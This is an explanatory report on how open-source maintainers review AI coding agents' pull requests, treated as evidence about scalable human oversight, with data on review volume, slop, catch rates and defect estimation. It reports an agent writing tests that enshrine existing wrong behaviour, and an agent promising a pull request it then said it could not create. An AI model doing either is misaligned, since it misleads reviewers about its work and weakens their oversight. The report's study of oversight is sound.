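# Open-source maintainers reviewing AI-written contributions: what it shows about human oversight of AI

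## What is being tested when a maintainer reviews AI-written code?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Anyone can propose a change to a project, but it reaches users only if one of the project's maintainers accepts it. Since 2025, many proposals have come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a project's code, edit its files, run its tests and submit the result. Maintainers have had to decide whether each of these changes is good enough to ship. They do this in public, and often fix their mistakes in public too, so their decisions are evidence of how well people catch errors in an AI system's work, which also matters well outside software.

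Maintainers are often volunteers. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on Tidelift's mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. On a question about sources of income, a smaller share, 47%, said they received no pay for maintaining projects, and only 24% cited an employer's wages. Maintainers also often review changes from people they barely know. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code, but supplied under 2% of the commits (saved sets of edits).

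### One change, from proposal to merge

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, submitted for review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes a routine in which a contributor opens a pull request and the project's integrators review it, then merge it (accept it into the code) or close it. Linux developers do much the same by email, with messages they call patches. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, contributing by mailing list took real effort, which kept out most people who had not engaged with the project, and pull requests lowered that barrier. Pull requests may eventually be replaced. Of the 44 documents on adapting collaboration to agents in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), 20 keep the pull request as the unit of work and 11 would replace it.

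In January 2026 a developer on Microsoft's .NET team reported a bug in dotnet/runtime, the repository that holds the core of .NET, a platform with more than seven million active developers a month. The bug concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text in which four characters stand for three bytes. A program that decodes Base64 supplies the text and a block of memory, the destination, for the result. The decoder should skip any spaces in the text. In the reported case, the text had eight characters, four of them spaces, and the decoder had one byte to write. It worked with a five-byte destination but returned a "destination too short" error with a one-byte destination, which should have been enough.

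Stephen Toub, an engineer on the team, assigned the report to GitHub's Copilot agent a few minutes after it appeared, and later described the episode for Microsoft. The agent wrote the change, but a maintainer had asked for it. Maintainers request every Copilot agent pull request in dotnet/runtime, while in other projects the person running the agent may be unknown to that project's maintainers. According to *Explore Agentic Development*, a documentation page for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, the agent analyses the task and the repository, works in an isolated environment where it can edit several files and run builds and tests, and then opens a pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* adds that each step happens in a commit and that people can follow it in logs.

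GitHub's pull request page, *Fix Base64{Url} incorrectly handling small destinations when inputs contain whitespace* (2026), includes the agent's diagnosis. The decoder used the full length of the text, including spaces, to estimate how much it could process, and stopped before it reached the code that strips spaces out. The agent's fix sent these cases to the space-stripping code, which then checks whether the remaining content fits in the destination. The agent also wrote tests that reproduced the bug.

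Reviewers normally want a proposed change to pass automated tests before they spend time on the code. Passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem when the agent wrote both the code and the tests. About two-thirds of the lines in the agent's merged dotnet/runtime pull requests were test code, and Toub warns in an account for Microsoft that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat existing wrong behaviour as correct. Such a test passes now but will fail when someone fixes the behaviour, making the correct fix look like a mistake.

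Rahman and colleagues describe the reviewer's job as interpreting what a change is for, assessing its risks, asking for clarification, weighing the tests and deciding whether the project can safely take it. They separate correctness from what they call reviewability, meaning whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence and human accountability to be worth a reviewer's time. A correct change can be very hard to review if nobody explains it. The Base64 change was easy to review, and the reviewers mainly wanted more tests. The agent added tests for spaces in the middle of the text, for a related function that uses the same code, and for text consisting only of spaces with a destination of size zero.

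The maintainer's last step is to decide whether to merge the code. A project on GitHub can require approval from people with permission to change its code. GitHub's *approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that the project can also cancel an approval whenever someone pushes new code afterwards, so that nobody can add unreviewed changes. A maintainer merged the Base64 fix on January 16, one day and seven commits after the agent opened the pull request.

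The developer who had reported the bug later realised that there were more variations of it, reopened the report and submitted another pull request. The agent's code was correct and the second change left it as it was, but the agent had fixed only the case in the report. Neither the tests nor the reviewers had caught this. It would be harsh to call this an escaped defect, meaning a defect that passes review and gets merged, because the remaining bugs were there before the agent's change. However, a researcher counting later repairs could easily count it as one.

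In October 2025, in the same repository, Toub gave the agent a proposal to reject as invalid certain odd regular expressions (patterns that programs use to search text) that were being accepted. The agent made small, clean edits in the right places and changed the existing tests that conflicted with the proposal. Toub read the changed tests, saw that the old behaviour was a deliberate design decision, and closed the pull request. The code did what the proposal asked, but only someone who knew, or could work out, what the software was meant to do could see that the proposal was wrong.

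### Scalable oversight and natural experiments

Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for methods of supervising AI systems when their output is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Definitions differ in emphasis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 about making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also treats it as a training problem, which is how to give accurate feedback on tasks too complex for people to verify directly. *LLM Wardens* (2026) includes the volume of output as well as the complexity of the tasks. Maintainers mostly struggle with volume.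 They know their code well and could probably check most single changes properly, but they don't have time to do that for every change. Their verdicts also decide what ships, and affect how the next model is trained only indirectly, if at all. Code review therefore only partly matches scalable oversight as researchers usually define it. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code, which maintainers have been trying to do since 2025.

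A natural experiment is a comparison that researchers did not arrange but can use to estimate an effect. The textbook case is cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water to the same districts, but one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, so the physician John Snow could compare deaths among their customers. The arrival of coding agents created a similar comparison in open source. After GitHub's agent became available in May 2025, the same maintainers were judging changes by people and changes by agents, in the same repositories and against the same tests. This comparison is much rougher than Snow's because tasks were not assigned even approximately at random. The .NET team, for example, gave its agent tasks that were more bounded than those its engineers took on.

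Maintainer review is more realistic than a laboratory study, where researchers can plant errors and know exactly how many there are, but a participant who misses one loses very little. A maintainer of dotnet/runtime who misses an error may have put it into the software of banks and phone games. The reviewers are experts in the code they review, and outsiders can read what they wrote. The dataset *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 agent pull requests from GitHub up to August 2025, and its example of the workflow shows a person commenting on a change while the agent revises its code and replies. Some mistakes, though not all, also come to light after the decision, when somebody runs into a problem and fixes it, as happened with Base64, but this can take a long time.

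### Four outcomes and one formula

A defect is a flaw that makes code behave wrongly, insecurely or more slowly than it should. If every submission is either sound or defective, and the maintainer either merges or refuses it, there are four possible outcomes. The table illustrates them with invented counts out of 100 submissions.

| | Merged | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (70) | 63: useful work gets in | 7: good work is lost |
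| Defective (30) | 9: escaped defects | 21: review did its job |

Three quantities produce these counts. Call the defective share of submissions p, here 0.3. Call the catch rate c: the share of defective submissions that reviewers stop, here 0.7. And call the acceptance rate for sound work a, here 0.9. Out of all submissions, a fraction p(1 − c) is defective and gets through, and a fraction (1 − p)a is sound and gets through. The defective share of merged work is the first of these divided by their sum:

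defective share of merged work = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)a]

With the numbers in the table, that is 9 out of 72, or 12.5%. This is the figure that matters to users of the software, and it can get worse even if the reviewers do their job just as well. The table below keeps a at 0.9 and changes the other two values.

| Illustration | p | c | Defective merged | Sound merged | Defective share |
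|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 | 63 | 12.5% |
| More defective submissions | 0.6 | 0.7 | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| The same, with overloaded reviewers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 36 | 45% |

The reviewers in the second row are exactly as good at spotting defects as those in the first, but a third of what they merge is defective. Doubling p more than doubles the defective share because each extra bad submission also replaces a good one.

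Both p and c could plausibly get worse. GitHub observes that the effort of creating a contribution has dropped while the effort of reviewing one has not. This makes it easy to submit work that nobody has checked, which could raise p. As for c, Toub opened nine pull requests from a phone during one flight in January 2026, and estimated in the account for Microsoft that changes of that complexity each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review. Reviewers who don't have that time must let the queue grow or read faster, and they will probably catch less if they read faster.

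The formula treats every defect that reviewers catch as a refusal, but reviewers often get the defect fixed and merge the result. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 214 of 475 merged agent pull requests (45%) changed between submission and merging, and 102 of those 214 included a fix for a functional bug. About a fifth of the merged pull requests had thus arrived with a bug that a maintainer or the person running the agent found before merging. A catch rate has to include these corrections. They also add sound changes to the merged total. If 10 of the 21 caught defects in the first table were repaired and merged, the defective share would be 9 out of 82, or 11%.

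The more serious difficulty is that nobody outside the project can see p or c. GitHub shows how many pull requests a project merged and how many it closed, but very different situations can produce the same totals. In the last row of the second table, reviewers merge 66 submissions out of 100 and refuse 34, and 30 of the merged submissions are defective. Suppose that in another project only 30 of 100 submissions are defective and reviewers catch 90% of them, with a still at 0.9. Those reviewers would also merge 66 and refuse 34, but only 3 of the merged submissions would be defective.

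Later repairs help to distinguish two such projects, but they give only a minimum count of defects, because a defect that no one has run into yet looks like sound code. Refusals are even harder to interpret. In dotnet/runtime, a draft pull request closes automatically after 30 days without activity, whether or not anyone has read it, and maintainers have little reason to check later whether rejected code would have worked.

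## How much AI-written work arrives, and how closely is it read?

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, the part of a database system that works out how to answer a request for data. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, by one of the project's maintainers (Lamb, 2026), reports that its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. In early September, one account opened 12 in under three hours. Automated tests, which used to start within a minute or two, took more than seven hours to start on some days.

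Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests almost certainly came from short prompts to coding agents, probably with little human checking. This is a maintainer's judgement, and nobody has counted. The backlog is also an imperfect measure of volume, because it depends on how fast maintainers work as well as how much arrives. A rise from 300 to 500 shows only that submissions came in faster than people dealt with them, not that submissions grew by two-thirds.

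Lamb wrote in October, in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), that it often took weeks to get back to established contributors, and admitted that this was partly due to starting too many things at once. Review comments often got replies within minutes that looked like unedited AI output.

Godot (2026), the project behind a free game engine, described the same problem when it announced stricter rules for contributors in June. Pull requests had increased, the number of people able to review them had not, and review had become the engine's largest bottleneck. The project admits that it was short of reviewers before AI and had been able to ignore the shortage. AI has also made reviewing less rewarding. Godot's reviewers tolerate tedious reading partly because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer, and they find it hard to justify the time if their feedback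 goes to a machine. In February, Rémi Verschelde, one of the main maintainers, had complained about AI slop, maintainers' term for low-quality AI-generated submissions sent with little or no human checking. PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* quotes Verschelde as saying that maintainers had to "second guess every PR from new contributors" several times a day.

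Estimates that cover many projects are rougher. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other projects, surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about the quality of incoming work and how they check it. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reported the results in October. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, and people running projects with more than 50 contributors put it at close to one in three. That category includes bad human work and good AI work, so the figure doesn't measure p, the defective share of submissions. Maintainers who are fed up with slop may also have been more likely to respond.

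In the same survey, six in ten contributors said they go through AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Maintainers could still receive a lot of poorly checked code if careless contributors didn't answer the survey, if a few of them submit a great deal, or if people overrate their own checking. Some maintainers read the code themselves and some trust contributors they know, but about a quarter have no check in place for AI-assisted code.

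In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used weekly counts from 294 widely used repositories in 2023 and 2024 to project activity in 2025. Actual pull requests were 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week across the whole sample. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than projected. But these contributors supplied only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed more than once.

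The study doesn't identify which pull requests AI wrote, so the difference includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. It also excludes accounts marked as bots, which probably removes some agents. The 6.8% figure is still modest compared with what maintainers describe, most likely because the data stop in December 2025, before the problem was at its worst, and because an average over 294 repositories hides the few that were swamped.

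### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. Maintainers often rename or label a pull request that they consider slop, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, actively maintained GitHub repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. The search found 1,959. One researcher read them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786 in 76 repositories.

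The earliest is from July 2024. Contributors opened 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May. They opened almost as many in June (327) and July (335), the last months in the data. Two repositories account for 42% of the total. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the affected repositories had four or fewer.

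The figure of 76 repositories in 10,000 is a minimum, because the search finds a project only if its maintainers use the words it looks for. It would miss DataFusion, for example, whose maintainers use the label "Prolific Author". Some of the growth may come from the word "slop" becoming more common. But a fivefold rise between January and May 2026 seems too large for vocabulary alone to explain, and it fits what DataFusion and Godot report.

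Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, or 0.6%. This rate doesn't show how much slop maintainers catch, because a maintainer who calls a pull request slop has all but decided to refuse it, and the data leaves out slop that nobody recognised. Half of the refused pull requests closed within about six and a half hours. Maintainers could not have identified them by size. The median flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in an earlier sample of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. Maintainers merged about 85% of that earlier sample.

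Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked, so counts of disclosed AI work can be far too low. According to Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), pull requests with disclosed AI use made up 1.27% of Godot's merged contributions in recent release cycles. That figure excludes pull requests Godot rejected and AI use that contributors didn't disclose. More careful contributors may disclose AI use more often, since only about one in five respondents to the Linux Foundation survey said they never mention it.

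Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. The table lists the most common reasons, plus failure to build. A maintainer could give more than one reason.

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
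| Added nothing useful | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account opening many pull requests | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Did not build | 42 |

About a quarter of the pull requests (439) got no reason, though the paper's abstract says most did. These 439 are the largest single group, and 339 of them come from Transformers and Click.

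Maintainers rarely said they had found a defect. At most 106 pull requests, or 6%, either failed to build or didn't fix the underlying problem. Many of the other reasons, such as a broken rule or a suspicious account, don't require anyone to work through the code. Skipping that work saves a lot of time, but a project can lose good contributions. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes closing without comment three harmless, correct pull requests that fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. Neil, who maintains the project, didn't want its list of contributors to reward people for having AI fix typos. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of the cases that Raskin and colleagues studied, which is mild evidence that maintainers seldom misjudged them, though someone who submits dozens of pull requests may not bother to argue about one.

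### When work arrives faster than people can read it

Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for review and receives 30 submissions a week, each of which takes an hour to read properly. It can read 20, so the backlog grows by 10 a week. After ten weeks, 100 submissions are waiting, and if the team takes them in order, a new one waits five weeks. To keep up, the team would have to spend only 40 minutes on each submission. In general, if a team has H hours a week to review N submissions that each take t hours to read properly, the backlog grows by N − H/t a week unless the team cuts its reading time to H/N hours per submission.

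The team can also sort the submissions before reading them. A three-minute look at each of the 30 takes an hour and a half. That leaves 18.5 hours, which is enough to read 18 properly, and the team has to close the other 12 based only on the quick look.

Letting the backlog grow doesn't affect the catch rate, but good work waits longer and longer. Reading faster probably lowers the catch rate. Sorting protects it, because everything merged has had a full reading, but the team will refuse some sound work when the quick look misleads them, as Neil knowingly did. DataFusion's maintainers have done some of each. They let the backlog grow, then capped the number of pull requests an outside contributor can have open. They also used a script to pick out unusually prolific authors, and became much quicker to close pull requests when review comments went unanswered or the replies were clearly unedited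 agent output. Some maintainers also approved changes, apparently relying only on what an agent told them.

An hour per submission may be too low an estimate, because a submission that needs work has to be reviewed again. Lamb describes one that began with more than 1,200 changed lines. After several changes, the project merged a version with 191 lines, and what it did was much clearer. The software benefited, but this kind of review takes far more time than a refusal or a quick approval.

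AI might also speed up review. According to Zorz, people who use AI told the Linux Foundation that it cuts their review time by more than 40%. If a 40% cut reduced review from an hour to 36 minutes per submission, the team in the example could read 33 a week and would have no backlog. But these savings are self-reported, and faster review solves the problem only if reviewers catch as much in 36 minutes as they did in an hour.

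### How often people comment on agents' code

Public records show review comments, but not whether anyone read the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted review comments on 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. The pull requests came from the AIDev dataset, all in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Another 22.7% had comments only from AI systems that read proposed changes and report possible problems. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

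Maintainers may read more agent-written code than Duma and colleagues could measure. The study could not distinguish silent approval from neglect, so a change that a maintainer read carefully and approved without writing anything counts as unreviewed. Human-written code also gets few comments. In repositories that had both, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones.

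What people wrote differed more. When they commented, they left an average of 2.2 comments on an agent's pull request and 2.6 on a person's. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's work. Excluding those instructions and the commands that start tests and similar tools, the paper's counts come to about 1.4 comments per agent pull request and 2.4 per human one. The remaining comments still include remarks like "looks good to me". These figures give no evidence that people examine agents' work more thoroughly, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the change, so agents may have had easier tasks.

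Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, seem to have found the opposite, with more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. They studied 278,790 inline conversations (comment threads, each attached to one block of changed lines) from 300 projects up to November 2025. Threads started by a person averaged 1.76 comments if a person had written the code, and about 1.97, or 11.8% more, if an agent had.

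Both results can be true because they have different denominators, so people can comment on few agent pull requests and still have slightly longer conversations about those. If people started one thread on each of 16 agent pull requests and wrote nothing on another 84, Duma and colleagues would report human participation of 16%, however long the threads were. Zhong and colleagues would report the average length of the 16 threads, which would be the same if people had ignored 8,400 pull requests instead of 84.

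The longer threads may not mean closer reading either, because Zhong and colleagues count the agent's replies as well as the reviewer's. In two-thirds of the threads on AI-written code, the discussion continued past the reviewer's first comments and an agent took part. In one 16-turn thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create pull requests.

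Reviewers' opening comments were also less likely to lead directly to a change when the code was AI-written. Without any further exchange with an agent, 47.6% of threads on human-written code ended in a related change, compared with 17.5% of threads on AI-written code. The gap partly reflects longer discussions and rejected pull requests, because more of the AI threads led to a change later on, and a change counted only if the project eventually merged the pull request. Still, a reviewer who comments on an agent's code can expect more back-and-forth before the code improves.

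Reviewers' own accounts are fairly consistent with this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones at first, but respondents reported largely the same range of checks for both.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of what happens to review as volume grows. It studied a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. The company's reviewers are paid and work with the people whose code they review, and managers can change how review is done. Open-source maintainers mostly lack these advantages, so the results apply to them only loosely.

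In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company didn't limit its spending on AI coding tools. He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

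Output at the company more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use accounts for a smaller increase, to 1.46 times the earlier level, after allowing for whatever raised everyone's output at the same time. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

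The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
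| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and nearly all the extra work was either silently approved or not reviewed by a human at all. The number of pull requests without any human review grew roughly ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled. The company avoided the ever-growing backlog in the queue example mainly by letting work skip human review.

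Reviewers did not review AI-written changes less closely than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was in place, those labelled AI-authored were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The result was similar in open-source repositories, where people took part in reviewing agents' and people's code equally often. The amount of code to review seems to matter more than who wrote it, and when there is too much, human-written changes also get less attention.

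Reverts, which undo earlier merged changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A jump would have suggested that more defects were getting through. Authors also did not open an unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, although the researchers could link fixes to earlier changes only by author and repository.

The human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching much, or AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers conclude only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. The revert rate doesn't capture defects that someone repairs with an ordinary fix, or code that has slowly become harder to maintain. It also depends on people noticing problems, and developers who read less of the code may notice fewer of them, which would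 keep the rate low even if more defects were getting in.

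## How often do reviewers miss defects when people wrote the code?

To judge whether the human reviews that disappeared at He and colleagues' company had been catching many defects, we need to know how good human review is. Researchers have measured this by planting defects in code, asking developers to review it and counting how many find them. The results also give a baseline for judging reviews of AI-written code. If reviewers miss half of the defects in code written by people, missing half in an agent's code doesn't show that agents are harder to supervise.

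### Experiments with planted defects

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. They didn't tell the reviewers that the study was about security. Each reviewer got a version with one of two security flaws, both of them failures to check what a user had entered.

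Eighty reviewers got code with an SQL injection flaw. The code pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter text that changed what the command did, and 52 of the 80 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 reviewers got code that accepted a number without checking its range, which let users benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 of them (21%) noticed. The two flaws have the same cause and much the same fix, but many developers recognize an SQL injection on sight, whereas they have to work out for themselves what a negative number would do. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that made the code handle an unusual case wrongly, and 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it.

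The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. The remaining 60 people, 41% of all participants, never found the vulnerability. Some of them had found the ordinary bug and thought it was the vulnerability.

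*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers miss security flaws because nobody asks them to look. The researchers planted two flaws in a 160-line change that registers users of a web service. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's password and email address, unencrypted, to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. The study gave four groups, 150 reviewers in total, different instructions.

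| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the detection rate across both planted flaws from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as eight times the probability of detection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists added no improvement that the researchers could distinguish from chance, even though both had items pointing to the planted flaws.

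The one uninstructed reviewer who spotted the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about this kind of mistake. Three of those who missed MD5 said finding it wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A reviewer in an open-source project could likewise easily assume that the automated tests or the next reviewer would catch a defect.

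Developers may not realise how little they look for security problems in review. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, and only 9 mentioned security when asked which issues they focus on in review. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. This is a reason to be careful with other self-reports, such as the answers about checking AI-generated code in the Linux Foundation's survey.

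Reviewers miss many security flaws even when they know to look for them. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better reviewers. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

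Most of the issues reviewers deal with are unrelated to security. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. In the median review, developers working without help found half of the planted issues, as did developers who started from a review by GPT-4, now a very old model. The developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly looked at the lines it had commented on.

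Uninstructed reviewers in the two security experiments found between 3% and 65% of a given flaw's occurrences, so there is no single miss rate for human-written code to compare with the rate for AI-written code. The rate depends mostly on the defect and on what reviewers have in mind. Maintainers should do better than these participants, who had never seen the code and whose reward in the security experiments was a five-dollar donation to charity. But the participants had only a short change or a small program to read, and no queue of other pull requests.

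### Review and later defects in real projects

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) drew on interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments at Microsoft. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the study found that reviews were less about defects than expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions.

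*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing, and the paper questions whether every change needs the same treatment.

The 15% doesn't support their title, though. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that it is the share of comments that identify defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. If 15 of 100 comments identify real defects, the reviewers caught nearly all of the defects in code that had 16, but only a tenth in code that had 150.

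Czerwonka and colleagues also found that reviewers gave more useful feedback on code they had reviewed before, which is a reason to expect more of maintainers than of strangers in an experiment. When people reviewed a part of the code for the first time, the code's authors considered only 33% of the reviewers' comments useful. By the third time, the figure was about 67%. The share of useful feedback fell noticeably once a change involved 20 or more files, so familiarity probably helps less with very large changes.

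In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for the effects of review in released software from three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, toolkits for 3D graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They estimated how this number varied with review, adjusting for the component's size, its earlier defects and several other characteristics.

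Components where more changes skipped review tended to have more defects, up to an estimated two extra, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. What happened during review seemed to matter more. Among components where every change was reviewed, those with many undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases the researchers could test. In one release, Qt 5.0.0, components where at least 84% of changes were approved by the people who wrote them had an estimated five extra defects.

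Reviewing every change did not keep defects out of Qt 5.0.0. Of the 254 components with post-release defects, 222 (87%) had a review on record for every change, as did 90% of all components. By the paper's counts, about 18% of the fully reviewed components had post-release defects, compared with 23% of the others, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

The evidence that undiscussed reviews let more defects through is weak. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis with Qt data that McIntosh had supplied, and then with data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended heavily on which other variables they included. Models with no review variables explained the defects as well or better. If undiscussed reviews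 do let more defects through, the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company may have been worth much less than reviews with comments.

Krutauz and colleagues found a more indirect connection between undiscussed changes and later defects. Files that have had many defects tend to have more later, and they also tend to have more undiscussed changes. The two would therefore be correlated even if discussion prevented no defects. Review could still be useful. About 98% of the commits in Qt 5.0.0 were reviewed, which left very little unreviewed code for comparison, so a study of these projects could easily miss a real benefit.

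### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Studies of real projects can count only the defects that somebody has found. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset that Paul and colleagues built in 2021 from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. The dataset has 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that missed one. Paul and colleagues used it to study what helps reviewers and found, for example, that longer reviews caught more defects and that changes touching more directories were harder to review.

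The researchers collected these reviews to compare the two kinds, not to measure how common each is, so dividing 516 by the total of 890 doesn't give a meaningful catch rate, though the result would be 58%. A project's apparent catch rate can also fall for years after the reviews, as people learn of more misses. For instance, some Linux bugs that had passed human review were found only when an AI reviewer flagged them. The rate also depends on what counts as a defect, and maintainers can disagree about that even for patches they have already merged.

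Researchers can estimate how many defects reviewers missed by using capture-recapture, a method from wildlife research. Biologists catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. In software, two reviewers read the same code separately, and the defects each one finds take the place of a catch. Software researchers have used the method since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

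Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. B found 6 of A's 12, so B seems to find about half of the defects in the code. If B's 10 are half of the total, the total is 20. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general formula:

estimated total = (defects A found × defects B found) / defects both found

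Here, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 defects. Together the reviewers found 16 different defects, so an estimated four remain that neither saw. By this estimate, A caught 60% of the defects, B caught 50%, and the two together caught 80%.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. This is rarely true, because some defects are harder for everyone to find. Suppose the code contains ten more defects that neither reviewer thinks to look for. A and B would still find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 defects unseen instead of 4.

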